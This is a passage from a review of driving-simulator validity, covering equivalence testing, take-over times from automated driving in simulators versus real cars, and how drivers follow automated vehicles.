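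The two simulators ran the same software, one with a full-size car and the other on a desktop. People drove similarly in both, but their simulator results hardly predicted their faults on the road. Agreement between two simulators is therefore a poor substitute for a comparison with real driving. The weak link with the road may be partly because the assessor recorded faults that the simulator tasks did not measure directly, such as poor use of mirrors and driving too hesitantly.

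Validity also depends on whether the researcher wants to compare groups or judge individuals. Aksan, Hacker and colleagues (2016), in *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance*, tested 42 younger and 37 older drivers in a fixed-base simulator, and 62 of them also took a road test. In both settings, the older group did worse at changing lane, keeping in lane, controlling speed and driving overall, but no differently at stopping or turning. Individuals who did badly in the simulator also tended to do badly on the road in lane changing, lane keeping and the overall score, but not in speed control, stopping or turning. This simulator could therefore be useful for comparing age groups, but it would be a weak basis for deciding whether a particular person should keep their licence. Even the group results leave out 28 people who felt motion sick.

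Wynne and colleagues recommend that researchers validate their own set-up, even if it is modelled on one that others have validated. Knapper and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, each task would need its own validation, but that this would remove most of the cost and safety benefits of using a simulator. For emergencies, a reasonable compromise is to validate the same measure in a milder event, such as braking for a slow car. Researchers still have to assume that the simulator matches real driving in the emergency itself, and they should state that assumption.

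### Why "no significant difference" does not prove validity

Groeger and Murphy, Fernandes and colleagues, and *Speed perception and actual speed in a driving simulator and real world* all define absolute validity loosely, as the absence of a statistically significant difference between simulator and road. By Groeger and Murphy's count, only 6 of the 33 studies in an earlier review by Mullen and colleagues met even this standard.

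A significance test produces a p-value, which is how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. By convention, a difference is significant if p is below 0.05. A larger p-value may mean that the simulator is accurate, but it may also mean that the study was too small, or people's behaviour too variable, to reveal an error.

An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out a difference as large as the margin. It usually consists of two one-sided tests, one checking whether the simulator's average could be too high by the margin and the other whether it could be too low by that much. If the data reject both possibilities at the 5 per cent level, the simulator passes. Researchers can get the same answer by calculating a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference and checking that it lies entirely within the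 margin. The interval is 90 per cent rather than the usual 95 because each test leaves 5 per cent at one end.

Suppose a researcher wants to study effects on time headway of about half a second and sets a margin of 0.20 seconds. The same people drive on a real road and on its virtual copy. They leave an average of 0.10 seconds more in the simulator, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.40 seconds across drivers. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average difference, is 0.40 seconds divided by the square root of the number of drivers.

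| | 20 people | 80 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| Standard error | 0.089 s | 0.045 s |
| p-value for a difference from zero | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.05 to 0.25 s | 0.03 to 0.17 s |
| Significance test | No significant difference | Significant difference |
| Equivalence test, margin 0.20 s | Not passed | Passed |

A researcher who relied on the significance test would call the simulator valid after testing 20 people and invalid after testing 80, although the error was the same both times. The equivalence test gives more sensible answers. With 20 people, the true difference could be as large as 0.25 seconds, which is outside the margin. With 80, the simulator almost certainly makes people leave slightly too much headway, but the error is too small to matter for this purpose. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) lists a statistically significant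 difference that falls within the margin as one of the four possible outcomes of running both tests.

Failing the equivalence test with 20 people doesn't show that the simulator is bad, because even a simulator with no error would pass only about 40 per cent of the time with so few participants. By Lakens's formula, the researcher would need about 35 people for an 80 per cent chance of passing if there were no error, and about 100 if the true error were 0.10 seconds.

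Testing different people in the simulator and on the road would take many more participants than testing the same people in both. If headways in each setting varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.50 seconds, matching the precision of the 80 people who drove in both would take 250 people in the simulator and another 250 on the road.

Some researchers use a Bayes factor instead, which compares how well the data fit "no difference" with how well they fit some range of differences. Bu and colleagues did this for participants' trust in the car, which averaged 3.71 out of 5 on the road and 3.52 in the laboratory. The data were about three times as likely if the true ratings were equal as if they differed. A Bayes factor is better than treating a large p-value as proof, because it measures evidence in favour of "no difference". But it does not show that any difference is too small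 to matter, so the researcher still needs a margin.

### Testing relative validity

To test relative validity, the researcher measures the effect of a condition in both settings and subtracts one effect from the other:

D = (S₂ − S₁) − (R₂ − R₁)

S₁ and S₂ are the averages in the simulator under the two conditions, and R₁ and R₂ are the averages on the road. If drivers leave 0.5 seconds less in front of an AV than in front of a human-driven car on the road, but only 0.1 seconds less in the simulator, D is −0.1 − (−0.5), or 0.4 seconds. If relative validity were perfect, D would be zero. As with absolute validity, the 90 per cent interval for D should lie inside a margin smaller than the effect on the road.

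D is harder to estimate than an ordinary effect because it combines the uncertainty of four averages. Suppose *N* people are divided equally among four groups, one for each condition in each setting, and their results vary with a standard deviation of σ within each group. To estimate the effect of the condition averaged over simulator and road, the researcher compares one half of the participants with the other:

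standard error of the average effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

For D, each of the four averages comes from only a quarter of the participants:

standard error of D = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of D is therefore twice that of the average effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, detecting D takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Gelman (2023) explains this for experiments in general in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. The 16 in his title applies when the difference between the two effects is half as large as the average effect.

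This makes it easy to overlook a serious failure. A study with enough people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.5 seconds would have only about a 29 per cent chance of detecting a D of the same size. If AVs changed people's headway by 0.5 seconds on the road and not at all in the simulator, the study would miss the discrepancy about seven times in ten. Anyone who took a non-significant D as proof of relative validity would then wrongly accept the simulator.

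In the study by Knapper and colleagues, participants drove 2.5 km/h faster with a paper map than with a navigation system on the road, but only 0.7 km/h faster in the simulator. Because D was not significant, the researchers treated the result as a sign of relative validity, even though the simulator showed less than a third of the effect. The fixed order of the road drives may explain some of the gap, but 16 people are too few to tell.

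The phone call results show how arbitrary the cut-off can be, because almost equally strong evidence against the simulator led to opposite conclusions in two cases. Where the limit was 50 km/h, the p-value for D was 0.052 for the effect of a call on average speed, which counted in favour of relative validity. Where the limit was 100 km/h, the p-value was 0.049 for the effect on variation in speed, and the researchers concluded that relative validity was absent.

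A study needs far fewer participants if the same people drive under both conditions in both settings. Suppose critical gaps vary between people with a standard deviation of 1 second and the margin for D is 0.3 seconds. With four separate groups, the study would need about 1,500 participants to give a simulator that reproduced the effect perfectly an 80 per cent chance of passing. If everyone took part in all four combinations, and any two of a person's results had a correlation of 0.7, about 115 people would be enough.

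### Comparing a simulator with recorded motorway traffic

Researchers can avoid running road drives by using existing recordings as the benchmark. In *Mind the Gap*, Rebling, Alphan and Nenninger (2026) took drone recordings of traffic on German motorways and rebuilt the scenes in CARLA, a widely used simulation program. Twenty-five people drove through the scenes, and the researchers compared their paths and reactions with those of the recorded drivers.

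When another car cut in, people braked realistically in 89 per cent of cases. Their paths in simple lane changes also matched the recordings closely. The researchers compared the paths by dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one path in time to fit the other. A close match shows that people moved across in a similar way, but not that their timing was similar.

Manoeuvres that people had to plan matched real driving least closely. Participants started them 27 frames early on average, which would be about a second at 25 frames per second, and in 26 per cent of cases did not perform them at all. Rebling and colleagues mainly blame the simulator's narrow field of view and lack of a rear view. This is plausible, because a driver who wants to move over needs to know what is coming up behind, whereas a driver braking for a car that cuts in can see everything she needs through the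 windscreen.

However, the experiment had no version with a rear view, so it cannot separate this explanation from others. The recorded drivers were different people, in real danger, with their own reasons for changing lane, such as an approaching exit or a slow lorry, whereas laboratory participants had no destination to reach. The choice of scenes may also have exaggerated the problem. If the researchers started from recordings in which the driver made the manoeuvre, every driver in the benchmark made it by definition. Some other real drivers in the same position would probably have stayed in their lane, so the simulator may not account for all of the 26 per cent.

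The 89 per cent figure is hard to judge for a similar reason. Real drivers don't all brake in the same way when a car cuts in, and comparing the recorded drivers with one another would show how much agreement to expect. To test whether poor visibility explains the results for the planned manoeuvres, the researchers could rerun the same scenes with mirrors and a wider view. If it does, people should start later and complete more of the manoeuvres.

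### Repeating a test-track experiment in a simulator

A team at the University of Iowa controlled its comparison much more tightly by copying an experiment as well as a road. Two earlier studies in one American research programme had produced conflicting results about which warnings help a distracted driver avoid a crash. In a simulator, drivers responded faster after a brief pulse of the brakes or a sound combined with a visual warning. On a test track in Ohio, only a tug from the seat belt helped. The studies had used different procedures as well as different settings, so nobody could tell which difference caused the conflict.

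In *Replicating Test Track Protocols in a Simulator*, Brown, Marshall and colleagues repeated the track procedure in the National Advanced Driving Simulator, which holds a whole car inside a moving dome. They built a virtual copy of the track and told participants the study was about keeping a steady distance. Each person followed a car at 35 mph, about 34 metres behind it, and occasionally had to turn away to read numbers from a display at their side. A bonus rewarded them for doing both tasks well, in the same proportions as on the track. The fourth time they looked away, the car ahead changed lane and revealed a stationary vehicle. Some participants then heard a warning, some felt the seat belt tighten, and some got no warning.

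The team compared the time-to-collision at each stage, meaning how many seconds remained before the driver would hit the stationary vehicle.

| Moment | Planned | Test track | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to read the numbers | 5.5 s | 5.41 s | 5.52 s |
| Numbers appear | 3.4 s | 3.12 s | 3.33 s |
| Warning | 2.1 s | 2.06 s | 2.12 s |
| Driver has looked back at the road | not planned | 1.03 s | 0.44 s by eye tracker, 1.16 s by video |

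The simulator reproduced the timing of the event well, with less deviation from the plan than on the track. But this precision meant excluding 20 of the 56 people who enrolled, mostly because they were too far from the car ahead or weren't looking away when the event began.

The last row shows why the measurement method has to match too. In the simulator, the times at which drivers looked back were 0.72 seconds later when recorded by an eye tracker than when coded by people from video. With only the eye tracker, a researcher would have concluded that drivers looked back much later in the simulator than on the track, but the video suggests that they looked back slightly earlier.

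Drivers in the simulator also looked up sooner after the warning than those on the track. But they had turned to the numbers 0.4 to 0.6 seconds sooner, so they looked away for about the same time overall. Brown and colleagues concluded that a simulator can replicate test-track results if researchers carefully match the timing of events. They based this on how similar the averages and ranges were, and did not set in advance how large a difference they would accept.

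The team also ran the procedure on an ordinary virtual road and found no significant difference from the virtual track in where people looked. They took this to mean that the scenery need not match exactly. They may be right, but the 36 remaining participants were split across two courses and three warning conditions, and with only about six people in each combination, the study could easily have missed a large difference. People who heard the warning sound also seemed somewhat more cautious on the road course.

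The close match in timing may depend on the procedure, the simulator or both. Brown and colleagues describe an earlier study by Hoffman and colleagues, in which drivers in another moving-base simulator did not distinguish between normal and hard braking the way drivers on a test track had. The Iowa simulator is among the most advanced in the world, with a 360-degree view and room to move over 400 square metres. Brown and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to smaller simulators, the kind most laboratories have.

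## Taking back control: simulator results against road results

The drivers in the Iowa experiment were already steering when they looked away, but a person using Level 3 automation may have been reading for ten minutes when the car issues a take-over request. She has to notice the request, put down anything she is holding, find the wheel and pedals, look at the traffic and decide what to do. Researchers have timed people doing this in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in simulators.

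### What researchers measure

The clock usually starts at the request. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, list four moments that researchers may record:

1. The driver's eyes leave whatever she was doing.
2. She looks at the road.
3. She puts her hands on the wheel.
4. She takes over by steering, braking or pressing a button.

The time to the fourth is the take-over time, which most papers report. Its length depends partly on when researchers stop the clock. Many stop it when the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. Others wait for the driver to press a button, which may take longer. Researchers often compare the take-over time with the time budget, which runs from the request until the car would hit something or the automation would reach its limit.

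A driver who takes over quickly may still not be in control. People tend to respond fastest in the most urgent situations, sometimes by braking or swerving dangerously. Researchers also measure how long the driving takes to become stable again, and this time depends on the measure used. Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, cites a simulator study by Merat and others in which drivers needed about 40 seconds to steady the car after the automation handed over without a request. In his own simulator experiment, drivers could choose when to take over. They kept their position in the lane about as well as in ordinary driving from the start, but their steering varied more for the whole 20 seconds that he analysed.

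### A literature built in simulators

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments from 2000 to 2018, with 4,556 participants. Only five of the experiments used a real car, so De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, put the share done in simulators at 96 per cent. They estimated that the total number of experiments had since reached at least 200.

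Average take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiments to find out what makes people take over faster or slower.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on take-over time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| A visual task with nothing in the hands, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
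| A request, instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| The second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A request with sound instead of a purely visual one (five experiments at most) | −1.41 s |

Drivers took longer to take back control when they were given more time to do it. A driver who is in no hurry may check her mirrors and adjust her seat first, so her take-over time reflects her willingness to act as well as her ability. This is a reason to doubt that simulator times carry over to the road, where the danger is real.

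The meta-analysis could not settle that question, because it put the five real-car experiments in the same category as moving-base simulators. Average takeover times were similar across categories, at 2.67 seconds for the simplest simulators, 2.84 for the middle group and 2.57 for the most realistic group, which included the real cars. The averages left out people who never responded, so they probably made drivers look quicker than they were. Zhang and colleagues thought that simulators might show the direction of an effect correctly even if the times were wrong. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) still cites their finding that people with longer time budgets generally take over more slowly but perform better.

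De Winter and Stanton had both run take-over experiments before they and Eisma criticised the field. Their main objection was to the usual scenario, in which the car gives the driver 5 to 7 seconds to avoid an obstacle. At 120 km/h, a car would have to detect the obstacle 233 metres away to give 7 seconds' warning. If it could do that reliably, they argued, it should also be able to brake or steer by itself. They also noted that participants typically drove for only 36 minutes, often with several take-overs, and so had little chance to become drowsy. These objections would apply equally to the same experiment on a test track, where a real car would make the motion and danger more realistic but not the reason for the request.

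### The same request in a simulator and in a Tesla

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton compared take-overs in a simulator with take-overs on public roads. One group drove on a virtual motorway in a fixed-base simulator at the University of Southampton. Another 12 people drove a Tesla Model S on the M40 and M42 motorways in England, with its Autopilot system steering and controlling the speed. A qualified safety driver sat beside them.

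Every 30 to 45 seconds, a symbol and a recorded voice prompted the driver to resume control or to switch the automation back on. In the Tesla, the symbol appeared on an iPad next to the dashboard. There was no emergency, and Eriksson told the drivers to respond only when they felt it was safe.

| | Simulator | Tesla on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Taking back control, median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Taking back control, fastest and slowest | 1.97 and 25.75 s | 1.21 and 15.41 s |
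| Switching the automation on, median | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |
| Switching the automation on, fastest and slowest | 2.82 and 23.88 s | 1.33 and 25.16 s |

The median driver took 32 per cent less time to take back control on the road than in the simulator, and 24 per cent less time to switch the automation on. *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* (Eriksson, de Winter and Stanton, 2018) summarises the difference as about 30 per cent. The simulator therefore lacked absolute validity for these times.

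However, the times were distributed similarly in both settings, with most people responding within a few seconds and a few taking much longer. This is useful to designers because a car that allows only enough time for the median driver would leave many people too little. Eriksson also considers this similarity strong evidence of relative validity, but it supports that claim only loosely.

He matched each of the 12 road drivers with a simulator driver of the same sex and similar age and experience. He then sorted each group's times from shortest to longest and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two lists. Sorting makes a high correlation very likely. For example, the numbers from 1 to 5 have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares, even though the squares rise to 25. The result shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, but not that a driver who is slow in the simulator would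 also be slow on the road.

The effect of a distracting task would have been a better test of relative validity, but only the simulator drivers did one. Reading a magazine added about 1.5 seconds to their median take-over time. Only the difference between the two kinds of request can be compared across both settings. In the simulator, people took 0.36 seconds longer to take control back than to hand it over, whereas on the road they took 0.10 seconds less. This discrepancy between the settings is small and may be due to the controls, but the correlation of 0.97 does not reflect it.

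The controls may also explain much of the overall difference in response times. Simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen in the centre of the dashboard, while Tesla drivers could brake, turn the wheel or push a lever beside it. Eriksson thinks the touchscreen mattered less than the setting, because earlier studies of other in-car tasks had also found faster responses on the road. To check, he would have needed to give the simulator drivers the same controls as the Tesla drivers.

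The two groups also differed. The road drivers had taken extra driver training for insurance purposes and had used driver-assistance systems before. Nobody encouraged them to take their hands off the wheel. These twelve people may also have been unusually quick. Eriksson's significance test makes this look extremely unlikely, but he seems to have counted each take-over separately. His test statistic was 10.4, and it could not have exceeded 6 if he had used only one value per road driver.

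Nobody had to hurry, so the comparison mostly reflects when people chose to act. It cannot show whether drivers in an emergency would also respond 30 per cent faster in a real car.

*Validation of a driving simulator for research into human factors issues* (Tomasevic, Horberry and colleagues, 2019) compared people's opinions instead of their response times. At Monash University in Australia, 20 participants rated how willing they would be to resume control of an automated vehicle, and how safe they felt, in various situations on the road and in a simulator. The ratings were similar in both, which supports using the simulator to study when people would prefer to drive themselves. But people who are equally willing to take over in both could still be slower to do so in one of them.

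### Urgent requests on a test track

Researchers generally need a closed track to study urgent take-over requests in a real car. *The real T(h)OR* (2019) introduced an experiment in which a robot drove the car and participants had to avoid a real obstacle. Wintersberger, Schartmüller and colleagues (2021) appear to give the full results in *Evaluation of Imminent Take-Over Requests With Real Automation on a Test Track*. The 22 participants each responded to four urgent requests. They were reading on a handheld device before some requests and doing an auditory task before others.

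Participants in a real car reacted significantly faster than participants in earlier simulator studies. The type of task barely affected their reaction times, although holding a device had added 1.33 seconds in the meta-analysis. But people who had been using the handheld device drove worse after taking over and got into more dangerous situations, so measuring only reaction times would have missed most of the task's effect. The reason people reacted faster than in simulators is less clear, because the earlier studies had different participants and procedures.

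Drivers do not always take over faster in real cars than in simulators. For *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) had 17 Volvo employees follow another car around a Swedish test track at up to 70 km/h. While participants played a game on a tablet, a person in the back seat secretly drove. When asked to take over, participants took an average of 3.22 seconds to switch off the supposed automation. This is close to the roughly 3.20 seconds predicted from Zhang and colleagues' data, which came mostly from simulators, for a time budget of 10 seconds. The time budget in this experiment was 9 to 11 seconds.

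This match may be partly a coincidence, because participants had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds. After 14 minutes of automation, four of them let go too early and had to try again. Nobody made this mistake after 4.5 minutes. Excluding those four people reduced the difference in average take-over time between the long and short periods from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds, so most of the apparent slowing after the longer period came from trouble with the buttons.

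Simulator studies had also found that people steer later and more abruptly after automation than when they have been driving all along. On the track, where participants steered through a layout of traffic cones, they began steering earlier after automation (3.2 to 3.4 seconds before reaching the cones) than in ordinary driving (3.0 seconds). After automation they also drove about 3 km/h faster and accelerated slightly harder, but nobody crashed.

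The timing of the request may explain this better than the use of a real car. In many simulator studies, the obstacle comes into view at the moment of the request, so drivers use part of the available time getting their hands and eyes ready. On the track, the request came 5 to 7 seconds before the cones came into view, and participants had already practised driving through them.

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, used a more dangerous event. Forty-eight people drove for half an hour before the car ahead changed lane and revealed a stationary balloon car about 3 seconds away. Fifteen of them steered while cruise control managed the speed. The other 33 used simulated automation and received a request to take over either 9 or 18 seconds before they would have hit the balloon car.

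Nobody hit the obstacle. In an earlier track experiment by Victor and others that used the same scenario, about a third of drivers crashed after supervising a Level 2 car that gave no warning. Being in a real car was evidently not enough to keep people ready to act.

On the track, the time budget had little effect on how quickly people looked up, put their hands on the wheel and switched off the automation. In simulators, people with more time have generally taken longer. But although one group on the track had twice as long as the other, both saw the same six-second countdown on the dashboard, so they had no reason to think their budgets differed. People with the longer budget did brake earlier, sometimes before the balloon car came into view.

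Pipkorn concluded in a doctoral thesis on this research that the effects of automation seem less severe than they did before these studies. That fairly describes what drivers did, but it doesn't show that simulators exaggerate the effects, because simulator drivers might have done just as well with the same early request.

### Where drivers look afterwards

For *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) took a similar car onto public roads in Gothenburg. They told the participants, 30 Volvo employees, that the man in the back seat was there for safety, but he drove the car whenever the "automation" was on. Participants could use their phones or read, and each received four requests to take over during the hour-long drive. The researchers then coded where each participant was looking in every tenth of a second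 of video.

| Period | Typical share of gaze on the road ahead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 75% |
| Automation on, before the request | 41% |
| One second after the request | 8% |
| First six seconds after the request | 34% |
| 15 to 30 seconds after the request | 71% |

The take-over request drew people's eyes away from the road because the message was on the dashboard. In the test-track experiment with the cones, drivers also looked at the display before the road in 25 of 34 take-overs. A driver who switches off the automation after 3 seconds may therefore become responsible for the car when she has hardly seen what is around it.

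Attention took at least 15 seconds to return to normal, which agrees well with an earlier simulator result. When Merat and colleagues had the automation hand control to drivers who were looking away, 58 per cent of gaze was on the road as the automation switched off, and this share reached 80 per cent only after 15 to 20 seconds.

People's attention while the automation was on matched less well. They looked at the road 54 per cent of the time in another simulator study but 41 per cent in real traffic in Gothenburg, where one might have expected them to be more watchful. Some may have relaxed there because they believed a safety driver was watching. One person looked away for about five minutes, whereas the Dutch driving assessors kept checking the traffic.

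### Which findings carried over

In the meta-analysis, people took over about a second faster the second time. Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023), in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, had twenty people drive a route in the San Francisco Bay Area in real rush-hour traffic, in a car with a hidden driver. They also became faster at taking back control as they gained experience, and the automation had almost no effect on how they drove afterwards.

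In Gothenburg, however, repetition made no clear difference to how much people looked at the road after a request. Practice seems to make drivers quicker with the controls, but there is less evidence that it helps them take in the traffic sooner. Four requests in one hour may be too few to show whether it does.

None of these studies timed the same people responding to the same takeover request, with the same controls, in both a simulator and a real car. Comparing the studies can therefore show where the results agree, but not whether the simulator itself caused a difference.

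| Finding from simulators | Result in real cars | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| People take over faster with practice | They did so in rush-hour traffic too | Yes, but their gaze did not clearly change |
| Eyes and hands move first, then the driver takes over, and full attention returns last | The order was broadly the same, often with an early look at the dashboard | Yes |
| Holding a device slows people down | It barely changed reaction times on a track, but made driving worse afterwards | Partly: the task mattered, but in a different measure |
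| People take longer when they have more time | They were about equally fast with 9 and 18 seconds | Unclear, because both groups saw the same countdown |
| People drive noticeably worse after automation | The effects were small when requests came early or were not urgent | Unclear, because the timing of the requests differed too |
| Take-over times in seconds | They were shorter in the Tesla and in one track experiment, but close to the prediction in another | No: the difference varies too much to rely on |

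## Drivers near automated cars: simulator results against road results

Drivers near an AV have to decide how much room to leave it. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) cites crash research in which the most common collision between an AV and a human-driven car was the human driver hitting a stopped AV from behind. Following distances also determine how many cars a lane can carry.

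Reddy and colleagues found only two traffic models in which people follow AVs differently from other cars. Both assume that people keep further back from AVs. One uses gaps of 2.4 seconds behind AVs and 1.8 seconds behind human-driven cars. Neither model's designers gave evidence for this assumption. Most researchers who have measured the distance report that people follow AVs more closely, or find no clear difference.

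### Do people follow automated cars more closely?

Researchers have used simulators, real cars on quiet roads, and recordings of ordinary traffic to study how people drive near automated vehicles (AVs). In *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (2023), de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij had people drive the same simulated route three times, with a different share of AVs each time. In *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* (2022), Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi put 18 people in a moving-base simulator in Gothenburg. They drove on a three-lane motorway where the other cars were either all AVs or all human-driven, starting either on the main carriageway or on a slip road. In a 2026 experiment, Reddy and colleagues had 47 people follow one car along a single lane, where they could not overtake.

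The field experiments are smaller. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested 18 people on a Dutch road and summarise two earlier experiments. Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested ten drivers in China, and Rahmati and colleagues (2019) tested nine at Texas A&M University. Other researchers used recorded traffic. Wen and colleagues (2022) used data published by Waymo, and Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, used data from AVs run by the ride-hailing company Lyft.

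| Study | Design and sample | What the AVs were like | How closely people followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Zwart and colleagues | Simulator, same people among 0, 50 and 100% AVs | Unmarked, with a minimum headway of 0.5 s (1.1 s for the other cars) | Median headway of 2.09, 1.70 and 1.35 s |
| Aramrattana and colleagues | Simulator, 18 people, traffic all AVs or all human-driven | Red, with a desired headway of 1.6 s (1.0 s for the other cars) | 3.0 s rose to 3.5 s on the main carriageway, 2.3 s fell to 1.3 s from the slip road |
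| Reddy and colleagues | Simulator, 47 people, four combinations of appearance and driving style | Recognisable in half of the drives | Up to 0.45 s closer behind a recognisable AV, not statistically significant |
| Zhao and colleagues | Field, 10 people | Recognisable or not | Closer if they believed in AVs, further back if sceptical, no change if they could not recognise the AV |
| Rahmati and colleagues | Field, 9 people | Unmarked, with the speed pattern of an AV | Slightly closer |
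| Soni and colleagues | Field, 18 people | Marked, but driven by a person | No significant difference |
| Wen and colleagues | Recorded traffic | Waymo's AVs | 2.23 s behind AVs, 2.38 s behind human-driven cars |
| Jiao and colleagues | Recorded traffic | Lyft's AVs | Closer behind AVs, partly for reasons other than drivers' attitudes |

The simulator results range from one second closer to half a second further back, while the one average from real traffic is 0.15 seconds closer, or about 2 metres at 50 km/h. The AVs in these studies also drove very differently, so the gap between simulator and road results may not mean that simulators exaggerate the effect.

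### A simulated AV drives as its programmer decided

Researchers must choose how closely a simulated AV follows, how fast it reacts and how readily it changes lane, and these choices are assumptions about vehicles that may not exist yet. De Zwart and colleagues assumed that AVs would use their quick reactions to drive close together. Their AVs could follow at a gap of half a second, below the 1-second minimum of many cruise-control systems on the market. Aramrattana and colleagues assumed cautious AVs that left longer gaps than the other cars and changed lane less readily. They chose these settings because earlier researchers had calibrated them with real data, but they recommend also testing AVs with shorter gaps.

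The two teams may therefore have measured how similar people respond to different vehicles. In the experiment by de Zwart and colleagues, participants could not tell which cars were AVs, so they could react only to how the traffic moved. As the share of AVs rose, participants followed more closely, drove at a steadier speed nearer the limit, and pulled away faster at traffic lights. The researchers call this social contagion, meaning that drivers copy those around them. If they are right, people would probably do the same around human drivers who followed closely, and would drive more cautiously on a street full of cautious AVs.

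An earlier British simulator study by Gouy and others, which Aramrattana and colleagues describe, supports this explanation. Participants followed a car while a line of AVs drove in the next lane. They kept a shorter headway when those AVs were 0.3 seconds apart than when they were 1.4 seconds apart. Drivers on the main carriageway in Gothenburg also left longer gaps when the AVs around them did.

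On the slip road, participants did the reverse, following at 1.3 seconds although the AVs were leaving more room than the human-driven cars had. Aramrattana and colleagues suggest that the AVs bunched in the lane participants had to join because they tended not to change lane. Participants had to squeeze in between two cars, whereas the human-driven cars had moved to faster lanes. A slip-road drive usually lasted only about a minute, so the few seconds after merging could strongly affect the average. The 1.3 seconds probably reflects how crowded that lane was more than how people felt about AVs.

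*Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, by Stange and others, that is harder to explain as drivers copying AVs. The AVs were programmed to be very cautious and stayed at least 2.75 seconds behind the car ahead, compared with 1.2 seconds for the human-driven cars. As the share of AVs rose from 0 to 75 per cent, participants drove more slowly and followed more closely. They may have been stuck behind AVs they wanted to pass. Interpreting a result therefore requires knowing how the AVs were programmed, though that alone isn't enough to predict how drivers will respond.

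Programmers' assumptions also affect simpler experiments. In *Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues, 2020), 48 people followed a car through a series of stop signs on a desktop simulator. Participants slowed down at much the same rate as the car when it imitated human braking, but their braking differed significantly from the car's when it represented an AV. However, the "AV" was a set of speed curves that the researchers had drawn by hand. It braked at a constant rate and accelerated at only 0.5 m/s², so it took about 27 seconds to reach 30 mph. The experiment shows that people don't match this style of braking, which a manufacturer might never use.

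A researcher can reduce the problem by testing at least two plausible kinds of AV. If people follow both more closely than they follow human-driven cars, the result depends less on the programmer's guess. In car-following studies, she could also record a real AV's speed and have the car ahead in the simulator repeat it. The replayed car can't respond to the participant, but a lead car rarely has to react to the driver behind it.

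### Separating the label from the driving

Even with a realistic AV, a difference in headway could come from how the car moves or from drivers knowing that it is automated. Reddy and colleagues tried to separate the two. In their 2026 experiment, some cars looked and drove like AVs, some only looked like them, some only drove like them, and some did neither. Participants first met these cars on a motorway and at junctions. In the final stretch, where the researchers measured following distance, the car ahead differed only in appearance. "Driving style" in this experiment therefore refers to how participants had seen the cars drive earlier.

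The team fitted the Intelligent Driver Model, the standard formula for following another car, to each drive. Two of its settings are the headway a driver considers safe while moving and the space the driver leaves when both cars have stopped. The typical safe headway was 0.45 seconds shorter when the car ahead looked like an AV and AVs had driven like AVs earlier, and 0.18 seconds shorter when it only looked like one. There was almost no difference when the car drove like an AV but looked ordinary.

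This pattern suggests that appearance matters more than driving style, but it could easily be chance, since neither had a significant effect on safe headway in the full statistical analysis. The clearest effect was at a standstill, where people stopped about 1.5 metres closer to a car that looked like an AV. They also stopped more than 2 metres closer in their second and fourth drives than in their first, whatever the car looked like, so getting used to the simulator evidently changed this distance more than the car's appearance did.

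The 1.5 metres is also an estimate from a fitted formula, not a direct measurement. The formula's estimates of the distance between the cars were typically off by about 14 metres, a quarter of the average distance of 56.5 metres. Reddy and colleagues warn against treating a single setting of the model as a fact about drivers. Their results are a reason to measure standstill distances directly, which researchers could do at any traffic light in a city with driverless taxis.

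The two small field experiments seem to conflict on whether drivers must recognise an AV to behave differently around it. In China, Zhao and colleagues found no effect when drivers couldn't recognise the AV, so recognising it seemed to be what mattered. In Texas, Rahmati and colleagues used an unmarked lead car that followed either an AV's or a human driver's speed pattern, and drivers followed slightly closer when it used the AV's. Both results could hold if the Chinese AV drove much like an ordinary car and the Texas AV pattern was noticeably smoother.

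Mahdinia and colleagues later analysed the Texas data and found that drivers' speed varied 18.8 per cent less, and their acceleration 23.5 per cent less, when the car ahead followed the AV pattern. This is not very surprising, because anyone following a steady car can drive steadily too.

If people respond to AVs according to their beliefs, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, that would explain why the averages differ so much between studies. Samples with more enthusiasts would follow AVs more closely than samples with more sceptics. But Zhao and colleagues split only ten drivers into three groups, so at least one group had no more than three people.

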